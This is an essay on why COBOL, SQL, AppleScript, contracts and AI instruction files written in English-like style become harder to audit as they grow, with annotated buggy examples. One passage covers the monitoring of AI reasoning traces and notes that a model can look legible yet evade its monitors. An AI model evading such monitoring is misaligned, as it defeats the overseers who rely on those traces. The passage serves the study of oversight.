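# Why English-like formal texts become harder for people to check as they grow

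## What these texts are and what it means to read them

An English-like formal text uses words and sentences that resemble ordinary language but has exact consequences for a machine or a court. Examples include programs in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and queries in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases. Contracts and statutes are much older examples. Some of the newest are instruction files, the plain-text files with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that an AI coding agent reads at the start of each session, though an agent follows its file less strictly than a computer follows COBOL.

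People write formal texts in an English-like style so that readers without special training can check them. This often works for a line or a paragraph. Long texts are harder to check, and the difficulty can appear even in something as short as a rule about late payment.

### One rule in four notations

A supplier wants to charge customers who pay late. As a plain sentence, the rule might read:

> If an invoice is more than 30 days overdue, add a fee of $25 to the balance.

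In COBOL:

```
IF DAYS-OVERDUE IS GREATER THAN 30 THEN
    ADD 25 TO BALANCE-DUE
END-IF
```

The programmer chose the names DAYS-OVERDUE, which holds a number of days, and BALANCE-DUE, which holds what the customer owes. The other words are fixed vocabulary. IBM's *IF statement* explains that IF tests a condition, THEN introduces what the computer does when the condition holds, and END-IF marks where the conditional part stops. IS GREATER THAN means >. ADD ... TO does slightly more than the English suggests, because the computer also stores the sum in the item after TO, according to IBM's *ADD statement*, so the new balance overwrites the old one.

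In SQL:

```
SELECT invoice_no, balance_due + 25 AS new_balance
FROM invoices
WHERE days_overdue > 30;
```

SELECT lists the columns to show, FROM names the table that holds them, and WHERE sets the condition a row must meet. AS relabels a column in the output. PostgreSQL's *Querying a Table* explains all four with a small table of weather records.

And as a contract clause:

> 4. If the Customer has not paid an invoice within 30 days after its due date, the Customer must pay the Supplier a late fee of $25.

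"Must" creates the duty. Many contracts use "shall" instead, a word that the lawyers who draft the UK government's bills now avoid as a matter of policy, according to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024). The capital letters on "Customer" and "Supplier" show that these terms are defined elsewhere in the contract.

These four versions look like the same rule, but they do different things. The COBOL changes a stored balance, the SQL displays what the balance would be without changing the table, and the contract creates a debt. The COBOL lines also don't specify how often they run. If the supplier's computer runs them every night, it will have added ten fees to the balance of a customer who is 40 days late. The three lines are easy to read, but the mistake, if it is one, is in a schedule somewhere else.

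### One exception and one cross-reference

Suppose the supplier makes two concessions. Customers on a payment plan owe no fee, and when a customer disputes an invoice, the clock restarts once the supplier has answered. The contract becomes:

> 4. Subject to clause 9, if the Customer has not paid an invoice within 30 days after its due date, the Customer must pay the Supplier a late fee of $25, unless a payment plan covers the invoice.
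>
> 9. If the Customer disputes an invoice, its due date becomes the date on which the Supplier answers the dispute.

"Unless" introduces the exception. "Subject to" introduces the cross-reference and means "limited or restricted by", so where clauses 4 and 9 conflict, clause 9 prevails. "Despite clause 9", or "notwithstanding clause 9" in older drafting, would make clause 4 prevail. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Alternatives to "notwithstanding"*, the purpose of such words is to make clear which of two conflicting rules prevails.

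Suppose a customer disputes an invoice on day 40, after the fee fell due on day 31. It is unclear whether the customer still owes the fee. One reading is that clause 9 has moved the due date, so the invoice was never 30 days late and the fee lapses. Another is that the debt arose on day 31 and nothing in clause 9 cancels it. If the supplier never answers the dispute, the invoice may have no due date, in which case no fee can arise. Each clause is easy to understand on its own, and these questions arise only when the two are applied together.

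The COBOL version hides the dispute rule behind a name:

```
PERFORM FIND-DAYS-OVERDUE
IF DAYS-OVERDUE IS GREATER THAN 30
        AND PAYMENT-PLAN IS NOT EQUAL TO "Y" THEN
    ADD 25 TO BALANCE-DUE
END-IF
```

AND requires both conditions to hold, and NOT reverses the comparison after it. PERFORM sends the computer to the paragraph named after it, elsewhere in the program, and then back to the next line (IBM's *PERFORM statement* calls this transferring control). A reader of these lines has to trust that the name FIND-DAYS-OVERDUE describes everything that paragraph does. Any paragraph in a COBOL program can change any of that program's data, so this one might also alter the balance, and the reader can rule that out only by reading it.

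SQL has a trap of its own. The exception goes into the last line:

```
WHERE days_overdue > 30 AND NOT on_payment_plan;
```

The PostgreSQL documentation explains that a query returns only the rows for which the whole condition is true. But SQL has a third value besides true and false, for missing entries, and putting NOT in front of a missing value leaves it missing. An invoice with a blank payment-plan column is therefore not charged the fee, although most people reading "not on payment plan" as English would have charged it. The query also does not show the dispute rule. The program that fills in the days_overdue column has to account for disputes, and a reader cannot tell from the query whether it does.

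The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel tells its drafters that cross-references "can prove hard work for the reader" and that reordering the material can sometimes remove them. It is also cautious about defined terms, which shorten a sentence but leave the reader to piece its meaning together. This advice comes from experience, and the guidance cites no reader tests for it, but the late-fee clauses support it even though they are only two sentences long.

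### Local and global readability

*Local readability* is how easily a reader understands a single line, sentence or clause. *Global readability* is how easily a reader can tell what the whole text does, including how its parts affect each other. In that example, clause 9 has good local readability, but clauses 4 and 9 together have rather poor global readability.

*Legibility*, the broader notion, is how well a reader can work out what a text means and what follows from it. *Auditability* is whether a person with realistic time and skill can find the errors that matter in a text. It depends on the person and the time available as well as on the text. For example, a lawyer with a week may be able to audit a contract that a customer with a free evening cannot.

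A *specification* is a statement of what a system must do, as distinct from how it does it. For the supplier, one might be: "Every invoice more than 30 days overdue and outside a payment plan carries exactly one late fee, and every other invoice carries none." A *formal specification* puts the same thing in a language with mathematically defined meaning, which a computer can check against a program or proof:

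```
for every invoice i:
    fees(i) = 1   if overdue(i) > 30 and not plan(i)
    fees(i) = 0   otherwise
```

A checker would reject it if told that the program runs nightly, because the second night's run raises fees(i) to 2. But no checker can determine whether the supplier wanted a single fee or a new one every month. Somebody who knows the business has to read the specification and decide, and formal notation makes that harder. In *From Specifications in Controlled Natural Language towards Executable Specifications*, Schwitter and Fuchs observe that many specialists in the field a program serves would not understand a formal document and would hardly accept one as the contract for their software.

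Their remedy is a *controlled natural language*, a restricted part of a language such as English, with fixed grammar and vocabulary and often one exact meaning per sentence. A computer translates their version, Attempto Controlled English, into logic. In their example, a specification for a cash machine called SimpleMat, a customer enters a card and a personal code "that SimpleMat checks". A reader could think the machine checks both, but the system applies the phrase only to the code. It displays a paraphrase so that the writer can accept that meaning or rewrite the sentence.

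Schwitter and Fuchs add that understanding a text correctly also depends on how its sentences connect. In their system, a phrase such as "the personal code" refers to the closest earlier item that fits. Although this rule is exact, someone who inserts a sentence about a second personal code can change what a later sentence refers to without editing that later sentence.

Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, found the same gap between sentence and text across the field. Kuhn graded 100 English-based controlled languages from one to five on several scales, including precision and naturalness. A language gets a four for naturalness if English speakers recognise its sentences as English and understand them without training, but complete texts in it seem "very clumsy and repetitive". Attempto Controlled English gets a four. A five requires whole documents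 to flow naturally, and no language with the top grade for precision, which requires every text to have exactly one meaning that a computer can derive, gets one. COBOL gets a two, too low to count as a controlled natural language, because its statements use English words in an order that does not follow English grammar. Kuhn assigned these grades from descriptions of the languages, guessing where information was thin, so they describe how the languages were designed, and experiments are needed to find out how well people read the texts.

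### Understanding, predicting, finding errors

"Readable" can mean at least three things, and a reader can manage one of them and fail at the others.

A reader may *understand a sentence*, such as clause 9, well enough to explain it in their own words. A reader may *predict what the whole text does*. For example, given an invoice that the customer disputed on day 40 and paid on day 60, they can work out what the customer owes, or see that the contract leaves it open. Or a reader may *find a planted error*. To test this, a researcher puts a mistake into the text without saying where, and measures how many readers spot it, how long they take and how often they object to something that was fine.

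A single full stop in COBOL can separate all three:

```
IF DAYS-OVERDUE IS GREATER THAN 30
    ADD 25 TO BALANCE-DUE.
    ADD 1 TO LATE-NOTICES.
```

Only the first addition is limited to late customers, although the indentation suggests that both are. A full stop ends every open statement, so the IF ends after the second line and the computer counts a late notice for every customer. IBM's *Scope terminators* has a fragment with the same fault and recommends END-IF to avoid it. Someone new to COBOL will understand each of the three lines but predict the wrong result. Someone who knows the rule about full stops will predict correctly when asked about these lines, but may still miss the fault in a program of several thousand lines, where nobody has pointed to it. Readers can miss errors in contracts in the same way. Replacing "Subject to clause 9" with "Despite clause 9" reverses the priority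 of the two rules but leaves the sentence just as grammatical.

Auditors need to notice mistakes in a text. Measuring how well people understand sentences, or asking them how clear a text seemed, doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

Several kinds of evidence bear on why these abilities come apart as texts grow:

- Testimony from language designers can show what they expected readers to manage and where they later thought they had been wrong.
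- Theory can supply a mechanism, a reason why adding readable lines should make the whole harder to check, and so a prediction to test.
- Text measurements can show how often a feature occurs, for instance centre-embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, but not by themselves what it does to readers.
- Experiments with readers can show that a way of writing causes mistakes, usually with texts much shorter than the ones people worry about.
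- Case reports can show that a method kept one large document under control, with no second document for comparison.
- Repository studies, which follow files through their recorded changes, can show how texts grow in practice and what people delete, though not what anyone understood.

### The same question for AI

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text an AI model writes before its final answer. No court enforces it as it would a contract, and no computer has to carry it out line by line as it would a program. A trace can contain a false step and still end in the right answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics problems, found that this happens often, and more often on harder problems. Nothing in the study's set-up pushed the model to hide anything.

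Developers of advanced AI nevertheless rely on people and automated monitors to catch misbehaving models by reading their traces. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out the conditions that must hold for this to work, separating questions much as the late-fee example does. They want developers to report legibility, meaning only whether a person could follow the text, on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). They want separate tests for *faithfulness*, which is how far a trace reflects what actually produced the model's answer. They also want developers to measure the share of harmful behaviour that gets past a monitor, because a model can do well on legibility and faithfulness and still evade monitoring. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) likewise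 argues that evidence for faithfulness does not establish that a monitor will catch errors, or vice versa. A high legibility grade is therefore closest to the test of understanding a sentence, and is weak evidence that a person reading a long trace would find the step that went wrong.

People who read specifications written by AI are in the supplier's position. If a model writes both a program and its formal specification, a computer can check one against the other, but a person still has to judge whether the specification describes the right thing, probably by reading a long document they did not write. COBOL's supporters promised that managers would be able to read programs, and users of AI now depend on a similar promise about texts that a model can produce far faster than anyone can read them.

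## What the designers of COBOL, SQL and AppleScript promised and later reported

The promise that managers would be able to read programs is slightly older than COBOL. The designers of COBOL, SQL and AppleScript, a language that Apple released in 1993 for automating tasks on the Macintosh, each chose English words with a particular kind of reader in mind. The SQL and AppleScript designers later reported that their languages had mostly not attracted those readers, and one of COBOL's designers reported that the group had never set a test of readability.

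### COBOL and the manager as reader

COBOL took much of its English from FLOW-MATIC, a business language that Grace Hopper's group at Sperry Rand had built for the Univac I computer. The US Air Force's supply organisation, the Air Materiel Command, adapted FLOW-MATIC into AIMACO. John L. Jones, who worked on the adaptation, listed its aims at a 1960 conference, in a passage reprinted in HOPL's *AIMACO*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of programming languages. The aims included easing communication between managers and programmers by writing programs in English, and making systems easier to change because the programs would serve as better documentation. Jones reported that AIMACO had won over nearly all the sceptics in the command, but claimed only "at least some progress" in showing that it met its aims.

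On 28 May 1959, Charles Phillips of the US Defense Department brought computer users and manufacturers together at the Pentagon. According to *COBOL*, an early article with a sample program, they met to consider whether a common language for business computing was desirable and feasible. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 28th* gives the aims as easy readability and as much independence as possible from any one manufacturer's machine.

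Jean Sammet was one of the six people who wrote the COBOL specification. She gave a history of the project in 1978, which XPUB's *Materials* excerpts. The group intended novices to write COBOL and expected managers to be able to read it because the programs would be in English, a decision that dated from the Pentagon meeting. Sammet recalled that the designers concentrated on making the language easy to read, "although we never provided any criteria or tests for readability". They kept no record of their reasons for particular decisions, apart from whatever was in members' own notes.

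Without a test, people tended to argue about the readability of single lines. Robert Bemer, who had worked on a competing IBM language, remembered supporters of "add A to B giving C" clashing with supporters of "C = A + B". Bemer called the dispute trivial, and for checking a program it probably was, because a reader can learn either form in a minute and neither shows where else in the program C changes.

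Some people in the industry doubted the promise from the start. Fletcher Jones, the president of Computer Sciences Corporation, had attended the first meeting of the organisation behind COBOL. In a 1963 interview reprinted in HOPL's *COBOL*, he recalled promoters saying that vice-presidents could read programs after an afternoon's instruction, which he called "a laughable assertion now, as it was then". He was not neutral, since his company had developed FACT, a competitor to COBOL, but he conceded that FACT and the other narrative languages of the time generally had the same faults. He wanted a symbolic language instead, and pointed out that mathematicians had spent 3,000 years on notation and did not solve their problems in English.

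Sammet's own conclusions, quoted in a 1980 review in HOPL's collection, were about the design process. She concluded that designers need experience with real users and real compilers before they freeze a language, and that users should take part from the beginning. She also thought that many of the group's members would have refused to work to the timetable they were given if they had known how long COBOL would last.

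### Shneiderman's review of COBOL

The most useful assessment came from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist outside the design group who studied how people read and write programs. He interviewed 30 to 40 computer scientists and data-processing professionals about what COBOL had got right and wrong. His criticisms in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985) are more believable because he set out to defend the language, which he described as close to heresy for someone in his profession.

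Three of the problems concern how the parts of a program affect each other. A PERFORM statement could contain only the name of a paragraph, so a reader had to hunt for the instructions it stood for. Programmers often missed the full stop that ends an IF, both when reading and when writing. The original COBOL had only global variables, which every part of a program shared, so two programmers working together had to take care not to use one name for two different things.

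A short billing program shows all three. The supplier from the late-fee example charges customers $25 for paying late and now also gives trade customers $10 off. In COBOL, MOVE copies a value into a variable.

```
BILLING-RUN.
    PERFORM FIND-LATE-FEE.
    PERFORM APPLY-DISCOUNT.
    ADD WORK-AMOUNT TO BALANCE-DUE.

        (300 lines of other paragraphs)

FIND-LATE-FEE.
    MOVE 0 TO WORK-AMOUNT.
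    IF DAYS-OVERDUE IS GREATER THAN 30
        MOVE 25 TO WORK-AMOUNT.

        (500 lines of other paragraphs)

APPLY-DISCOUNT.
    IF CUSTOMER-TYPE IS EQUAL TO "TRADE"
        MOVE 10 TO WORK-AMOUNT.
        SUBTRACT WORK-AMOUNT FROM BALANCE-DUE.
```

This program leaves every customer's balance unchanged, although its first paragraph reads like a summary of the business rule: find the fee, apply the discount, add the amount. The full stop after "MOVE 10 TO WORK-AMOUNT" ends the IF, so the subtraction in the last line applies to every customer. For an ordinary customer who is late, WORK-AMOUNT still holds the $25 fee, so the program subtracts $25, returns to the first paragraph and adds $25 back.

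Someone who spots the full stop and removes it will fix only half the problem. The two distant paragraphs also use WORK-AMOUNT for different things, one for a fee and the other for a discount. A trade customer's discount overwrites the fee, and then the first paragraph adds the discount back to the bill. For customers who start with a balance of $100:

| Customer | Intended balance | Program as written | Full stop removed |
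|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on time | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Ordinary, late | $125 | $100 | $125 |
| Trade, on time | $90 | $100 | $100 |
| Trade, late | $115 | $100 | $100 |

After the repair, anyone who tests the program on ordinary customers will get correct results. To find the second fault by reading, they would have to compare two paragraphs that are 500 lines apart and don't refer to each other.

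Shneiderman wrote that COBOL's designers apparently believed English-like statements would let managers read programs, but that "the semantics of programming are at least as challenging as the syntax". Syntax is the form of the statements, and semantics is what they do. In the billing program, English helps with the syntax. A manager can see that SUBTRACT takes one number from another, but still has to work out which number WORK-AMOUNT holds when that statement runs.

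Of the three features, only the full stop clearly comes from imitating English. Global variables and jumps to distant code would cause the same trouble in a language made of symbols. So Shneiderman's account supports only the claim that English wording left the hardest part of reading a program as hard as before. It doesn't show that the wording made programs harder to read, except perhaps by leading people to expect too much.

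Changes to COBOL could also reduce these problems without giving up the English. The 1974 revision let a program pass chosen values to a separate routine, so the two did not have to share all their data. Shneiderman suggested a keyword to close an IF statement, and COBOL now has one, END-IF, which IBM recommends.

### SQL and the reader without training

SQL grew out of a 1970 proposal by Edgar Codd of IBM to store data in tables and query them in languages taken from algebra and logic. Users would describe the data they wanted, and the computer would work out how to find it. Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce, also at IBM, admired the idea but thought the notation would put people off. As Chamberlin recalled in Frana's *An Interview with Donald D. Chamberlin* (2001), Codd used Greek letters and logical symbols that nobody could type. Chamberlin and Boyce's first attempt at a friendlier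 language, SQUARE, still had some mathematical notation. Its 1974 successor, SEQUEL (Structured English Query Language), used only English keywords. They later shortened the name to SQL after a trademark complaint.

Chamberlin (2024) recalls in *50 Years of Queries* that SQL's designers had in mind readers like urban planners and insurance analysts, who needed answers from a lot of data but did not want to become programmers. The designers wanted queries to have a "walk-up-and-read" property, meaning that in simple cases someone with no special training could understand a query just by reading it. This promise was more careful than the one about vice-presidents because it was limited to simple cases.

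Chamberlin told Frana that the English keywords didn't make Codd's ideas any simpler and "just made them look simple". Out of context this sounds like a confession. Chamberlin's point was that the ideas had been simple all along and that the mathematics had hidden this. Still, keywords can make a complicated query look simple too. One of the questions that Chamberlin and Boyce used for practice was which employees earn more than their managers. With slightly different names, their answer looks like this:

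```
SELECT worker.name
FROM staff AS worker, staff AS boss
WHERE worker.manager = boss.name
  AND worker.salary > boss.salary;
```

Every word in the query is familiar, but the query depends on an idea that readers can't get from knowing English. The second line makes the database treat one table as two and pair every row with every row. The third line then keeps only the pairs in which the second person manages the first. The query also assumes that no two people on the staff have the same name.

 

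If someone else has the same name as a manager, the query compares the worker with both of them. A worker who earns $50,000 and whose actual manager earns $60,000 will appear in the list if the manager's namesake earns $40,000. The reader has to look outside the query to find out whether names in the table are unique.

In another of Chamberlin's examples, a chain of stores records each day's customers, sales and returned goods, and an analyst asks for each store's average revenue per customer. SQL's averaging function leaves out any day with a missing figure, which Chamberlin considers arguably the best available approximation. But if a store tends to skip its paperwork on bad days, its average will be too high, and a reader can't tell this from the word AVG. A database designer can avoid missing values by splitting the table into three, but the analyst's short query then has to join all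 three. How hard the query is to read therefore depends partly on how somebody else designed the tables.

Chamberlin also traces a standard criticism of SQL to its English model. Programmers like a language to be *orthogonal*, meaning that its parts combine freely and do not affect each other in hidden ways. SQL is not orthogonal. GROUP BY, for example, works only in certain places and has side effects. Chamberlin and Boyce had modelled the language on a small subset of English for people who were not programmers, and "English, of course, is not an orthogonal language". This causes problems mainly in longer queries, where more parts have to combine.

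SQL was easier to read than COBOL in one respect, because the reader did not have to follow the computer's steps. Keeping it that way took work. Chamberlin told Frana about two colleagues planning how the system should carry out an instruction to give a 10% raise to everybody earning less than $25,000. An efficient method was to go through the staff in order of salary. But each raise moved an employee further along the list, where the system would reach them again and give them another. Someone on $10,000 would have had ten raises and finished on about $25,900. The colleagues found the fault on Halloween, and database engineers still call it the Halloween problem. They treated it as a fault in the system and looked for a way to make it do what the sentence appeared to mean.

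In *50 Years of Queries*, Chamberlin writes that he and Boyce "were wrong about the predominant usage of SQL". The occasional users they expected mostly did not adopt it, and professional programmers became its main users, typically by putting queries inside programs in other languages. However, Chamberlin and Boyce's original paper, *SEQUEL* (1974), had said the language was for professional programmers as well as occasional users. SQL is still the most widely used query language, though Chamberlin thinks nobody can know whether trying to make it readable without training helped it spread. IBM tested SEQUEL on students, while COBOL's designers had done less to test their language.

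### AppleScript and the casual programmer

AppleScript went furthest in imitating English. A script can refer to "the first character of every word whose style is bold". The designers wanted non-programmers to be able to automate their own work, such as copying prices from a database into a catalogue. Cook, who led the design, reports in *AppleScript* (2006) that the team planned for scripts of a few hundred lines at most, each written by one person and maintained by a series of others at long intervals. The team also wanted scripts to be readable so that users could check that they contained nothing malicious.

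Apple tested AppleScript on novices by showing them scripts and asking what they thought the scripts did. They tended to think that "put x into y" would leave x empty, so the team changed the wording to "copy x into y". The change made a single line clearer, and COBOL's designers had no procedure that would have led them to it.

Other questions showed how ambiguous an ordinary English phrase can be. In one, people had to say what "count every line" would produce for a window with two lines of text. The possible answers included the number of lines, the number of words in each line, the total number of words and the number of characters in each line. Each fits some reading of the English. The next question replaced "every" with "each" to see whether people expected a different result.

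A third kind of question dealt with how lines affect each other. It had roughly this form:

```
put {10, 20, 30} into prices
put prices into saved
put 99 into item 1 of prices
```

The reader had to say what "saved" contained at the end. If the second line makes a copy, "saved" still begins with 10. If it only gives the same list a second name, "saved" now begins with 99, even though the last line does not mention "saved". Cook reports that casual users did not easily understand that two names could refer to one value. Controlled tests in early 1993 came too late for the team to change more than the wording. This confusion is a small version of the WORK-AMOUNT problem, and better English would not have removed it.

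AppleScript also borrowed words from the applications it controlled. A block of script addressed to Excel could use "cell" and "formula", while a block addressed to another program had a different vocabulary. The language's rules for recognising words changed at the start and end of each block, which Cook says made scripts harder to write. Readers also have to know which block a line is in, and the vocabularies are large. The AppleScript reference for Microsoft Word 2004 ran to 529 pages.

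Cook concluded that the experiment in designing a language that resembled natural language "was not successful". The many permitted variations confused programmers more than they helped, and small changes to a script could produce errors that baffled users. AppleScript looked like natural language but was as artificial as any other programming language. The team had built an alternative "Professional" form, in which the phrase about bold words became `{ words | style == bold }.character[1]`, but never shipped it. In hindsight, Cook thought Apple should have adopted it.

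Cook found AppleScript "easy to read" but "quite hard" to write. This makes sense because a writer has to know exactly which English phrases the computer accepts, while a reader only has to recognise one that somebody else got right. But the tests Cook describes used fragments of a few lines, so they provide little evidence about whether people could read a script of several hundred lines, and nobody in them had to find a planted error.

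The hope that users would check scripts for malicious code failed for the simpler reason that most people ran scripts but neither read nor wrote them. Cook concluded that readability was no substitute for a proper security mechanism. The same could easily happen with AI agents, because a readable instruction file or reasoning trace doesn't protect anyone if the people who run the agent don't read it.

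### The defence of COBOL

The historian Mar Hicks has defended COBOL, arguing that contempt for it partly reflects professional prestige and that people have blamed it for failures that had other causes. There is evidence for both claims.

Shneiderman found that many computer scientists disliked COBOL without knowing much about it. One expert on programming languages answered his request for comments with "What's COBOL?" Another called it terrible and ugly but struggled to explain why. A professor admitted being hostile to teaching anything in commercial use, and a researcher sneered at the "folly of an English-looking language". Edsger Dijkstra wrote that COBOL "cripples the mind", but he was about as rude about FORTRAN, which looks like algebra. Shneiderman proposed, half seriously, that computer scientists find fault with any language that many people use.

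Shneiderman lists many successes of COBOL, and several of them help readers. COBOL separated the description of data from the instructions that act on it, so a reader could look in one place to see what a record contained. It let programmers group different kinds of data under one name, an idea that later languages adopted. Its IF and PERFORM statements reduced the need for GOTO, which jumps to another part of the program without returning. A COPY statement let an organisation write a definition once and reuse it. Programs could often move from one manufacturer's computer to another's. Sammet had made a similar list, which included "readable language", and Shneiderman said it was close to his own impressions. These successes have more to do with how COBOL organised a program than with its English verbs.

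Hicks's other argument fits what happened in New Jersey in April 2020. After the pandemic caused a surge in unemployment claims, Governor Phil Murphy appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, the language of the state's benefits system, as the Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* reported. Later that month officials said they had enough COBOL staff, according to Michigan Public (2020). Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) says that the state ended up hiring no COBOL developers, because the problem was handling large numbers of online forms. A consultant told Michigan Public that most "COBOL problems" are not really about COBOL. Both sources had an interest in the answer, since Ad Hoc is a software company that works for government agencies and the consultant makes a living from COBOL. Even if they were right that COBOL did not cause the failure,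 that would not show that anybody could have checked the state's programs by reading them.

Old systems have handicaps besides their language. My TechDecisions, a trade publication, reported that before the pandemic Colorado had one full-time programmer maintaining its unemployment system and Rhode Island had three. Many such systems had no documentation, and many ran on outdated hardware. A 40-year-old program in any language would be hard to check under those conditions. When a programmer calls an old COBOL system impossible to understand, there is usually no way to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the language and how much from missing documentation or the retirement of colleagues who knew the system.

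Separating these causes would require comparing systems written in English-like and symbolic languages, of the same size and age, with equally good staff and documentation. None of the designers had such a comparison. Their memories are also selective. Chamberlin recalled SQL as a language for people who were not programmers, but the 1974 paper had also named programmers. Cook warned that the AppleScript team's emails were lost and that his account was subjective. The designers' accounts are more reliable on what they intended and what they failed to test.

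In 1985, about 25 years after COBOL's designers decided that English would make programs readable, Shneiderman was still calling for experiments in which professional programmers read, debugged and changed COBOL programs. He wanted to find out which variable names, indentation and ways of dividing up a program helped.

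## Theories of why growth makes English-like text hard to check

Experiments like the ones Shneiderman wanted are most useful when they can distinguish between rival explanations. Writers on programming have offered at least five explanations for why a text made of readable lines gets hard to check as it grows. They argued mostly from experience, but each explanation leads to a testable prediction.

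Testing them needs a text long enough to go wrong. Suppose the supplier's terms have grown to 20 clauses, with the late fee still in clause 4 and the rule about disputes still in clause 9:

> 1. "Business Day" means a day on which the Supplier's office is open.
> 2. An invoice is due 14 days after the Customer receives it.
> 3. The Customer receives an emailed invoice on the first Business Day after the Supplier sends it.
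> 4. Subject to clause 9, if the Customer has not paid an invoice within 30 days after its due date, the Customer must pay the Supplier a late fee of $25, unless a payment plan covers the invoice.
> 5. A payment plan covers every invoice that is unpaid when the Supplier agrees to the plan.
> 6. A payment plan ends if the Customer misses an instalment.
> 7. The Supplier may add an unpaid late fee to the Customer's next invoice.
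> 8. The Supplier must put each payment towards the Customer's oldest unpaid invoice.
> 9. If the Customer disputes an invoice, its due date becomes the date on which the Supplier answers the dispute.
> 10. The Customer disputes an invoice by telling the Supplier what is wrong with it.
> 11. The Supplier answers a dispute by replying to it or by staying silent for 10 Business Days.
> 12. If the Supplier accepts a dispute, it must send a corrected invoice.
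> 13. A corrected invoice replaces the original.
> 14. A Trade Customer may deduct $10 from an invoice it pays by the due date.
> 15. "Trade Customer" means a Customer that buys goods for resale.
> 16. The Supplier may stop deliveries while any invoice is overdue.
> 17. If the Customer returns goods, the Supplier must deduct their price from the invoice.
> 18. The Customer must return unwanted goods within 20 Business Days.
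> 19. The Supplier waives the first late fee in each calendar year.
> 20. The Supplier may change these terms by giving 30 days' notice.

Each clause takes a few seconds to read. But suppose a customer disputes the $100 June invoice and pays the $100 July invoice on time. Clause 8 requires the supplier to apply that payment to June, the oldest unpaid invoice. The customer has now paid the bill they were disputing, and once July's is more than 30 days overdue, they will owe a late fee on the bill they thought they had paid. Clause 19 waives the first late fee of the year, so someone who tests a single case may find no fee and conclude that the terms work.

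### The rules are harder than the notation

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. The essence is a set of interlocking concepts, which stays the same however a programmer writes it down. The accidents come from the languages and tools of the day. Brooks thought syntax errors were "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

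The problem with the July invoice is essential in this sense. The supplier could rewrite the terms in COBOL or in logical symbols and the customer would still owe the fee. English saves the reader from learning a notation, which is most of the work in a two-clause rule but a small part of it in a long contract. Some invented timings show why. Suppose symbols cost an untrained reader an extra minute per clause, and working out whether two clauses affect each other takes ten seconds in any notation:

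| Clauses | Extra time for symbols | Time for pairs of clauses | Share due to symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | 10 seconds | 92% |
| 20 | 20 minutes | 32 minutes | 39% |
| 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 55 hours | 6% |

English-like wording saves readers more time in longer texts, but the remaining work grows much faster, so the share of time saved falls. The real share would probably fall even more steeply, because a reader has to learn each symbol only once.

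So if Brooks is right, English should reduce total checking effort by a smaller proportion as texts get longer. An experiment that found the same proportional saving at 20 clauses as at two would be evidence against his theory.

There is some reason to doubt that notation and substance separate so cleanly. Brooks himself reports that most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist and harsh critic of COBOL, once spent several weeks designing a small program that recognises arithmetic expressions and proving it correct. He recalled in *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs* that most of the struggle was to find a good notation, and that a minor change in how the program handled its next character made the whole specification cleaner. A better notation can therefore remove work that looked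 essential, though it is not obvious that English wording is better in that respect.

### Pairs multiply faster than clauses

A text with *n* clauses has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of clauses. A text with 20 clauses has 190 pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900, about 105 times as many. The July problem involves three clauses (4, 8 and 9), not counting clause 19, which makes the problem harder to see. A text with 20 clauses has 1,140 sets of three.

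Most pairs of clauses don't affect each other. For example, the definition of a trade customer has no effect on the deadline for returning goods. But to know this, a reader has to consider the two together or trust that someone else has. Brooks thought software was unusually prone to this problem because programmers merge any two parts that are alike, so the remaining parts are all different and interact with each other.

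A long price list is a good test of whether interactions between lines make long texts harder to check. A list of 200 lines, each giving the price of one product, has 19,900 pairs of lines but almost no interactions. If interactions are the cause, readers should miss about the same proportion of errors in a long price list as in a short one, but a much larger proportion in a long contract than in a short one. If length makes readers worse at checking both to the same degree, the cause is more likely to be boredom or tiredness.

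Modular structure reduces the number of pairs of clauses a reader has to consider. Suppose a drafter sorts 200 clauses into 20 parts of ten, and each part affects the others only through a short summary at its head. Each part contains 45 pairs, which makes 900 in all, and the 20 summaries add another 190. The total falls from 19,900 pairs to 1,090. Dijkstra thought large programs needed some saving of this kind, and wrote in *Structured programming* that "we had better admit defeat" if the work of checking that *N* correct components fit together still grew exponentially with *N*. Brooks suggested cutting links between parts until the remaining links form a hierarchy.

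A repair can easily make one rule depend on another by accident. Adding "except an invoice that the Customer disputes" is the obvious repair to clause 8, but it makes the rule about payments depend on the rules about disputes. Changing the wording to "the invoice that the Customer names" fixes the July problem and removes that dependency.

Dijkstra's program for arithmetic expressions had the structure he wanted. Its procedures called one another in four layers, and the descriptions of what they did were no more complicated in the top layer than in the bottom one. He found this encouraging, although the program was only 39 lines long.

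### Meaning sits at a distance

*Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts* (Green and Blackwell, 1998) explains a vocabulary for discussing what makes notations hard to use. Thomas Green introduced the vocabulary in 1989 and later applied it to visual programming languages with Marian Petre. One of its terms is *hidden dependency*, where one part of a text depends on another and the link between them is not fully visible. Often the link is visible from only one end. For example, a web page shows which pages it links to, but not which pages link to it.

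The definition of "Business Day" in clause 1 affects late fees, returns and disputes, although clause 1 mentions none of them. If the supplier's office starts opening on Saturdays, an invoice emailed on Friday counts as received on Saturday instead of Monday, so the late fee arises two days earlier. Customers also have less time to return goods, and the supplier doesn't have to stay silent as long to dispose of a dispute.

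To find such effects, a reader has to follow every trail of links. Green and Blackwell say that the work this takes depends on how long the trail is, how much it branches and how hard each link is to follow. When there are many long branches, people "are tempted to make guesses and hope".

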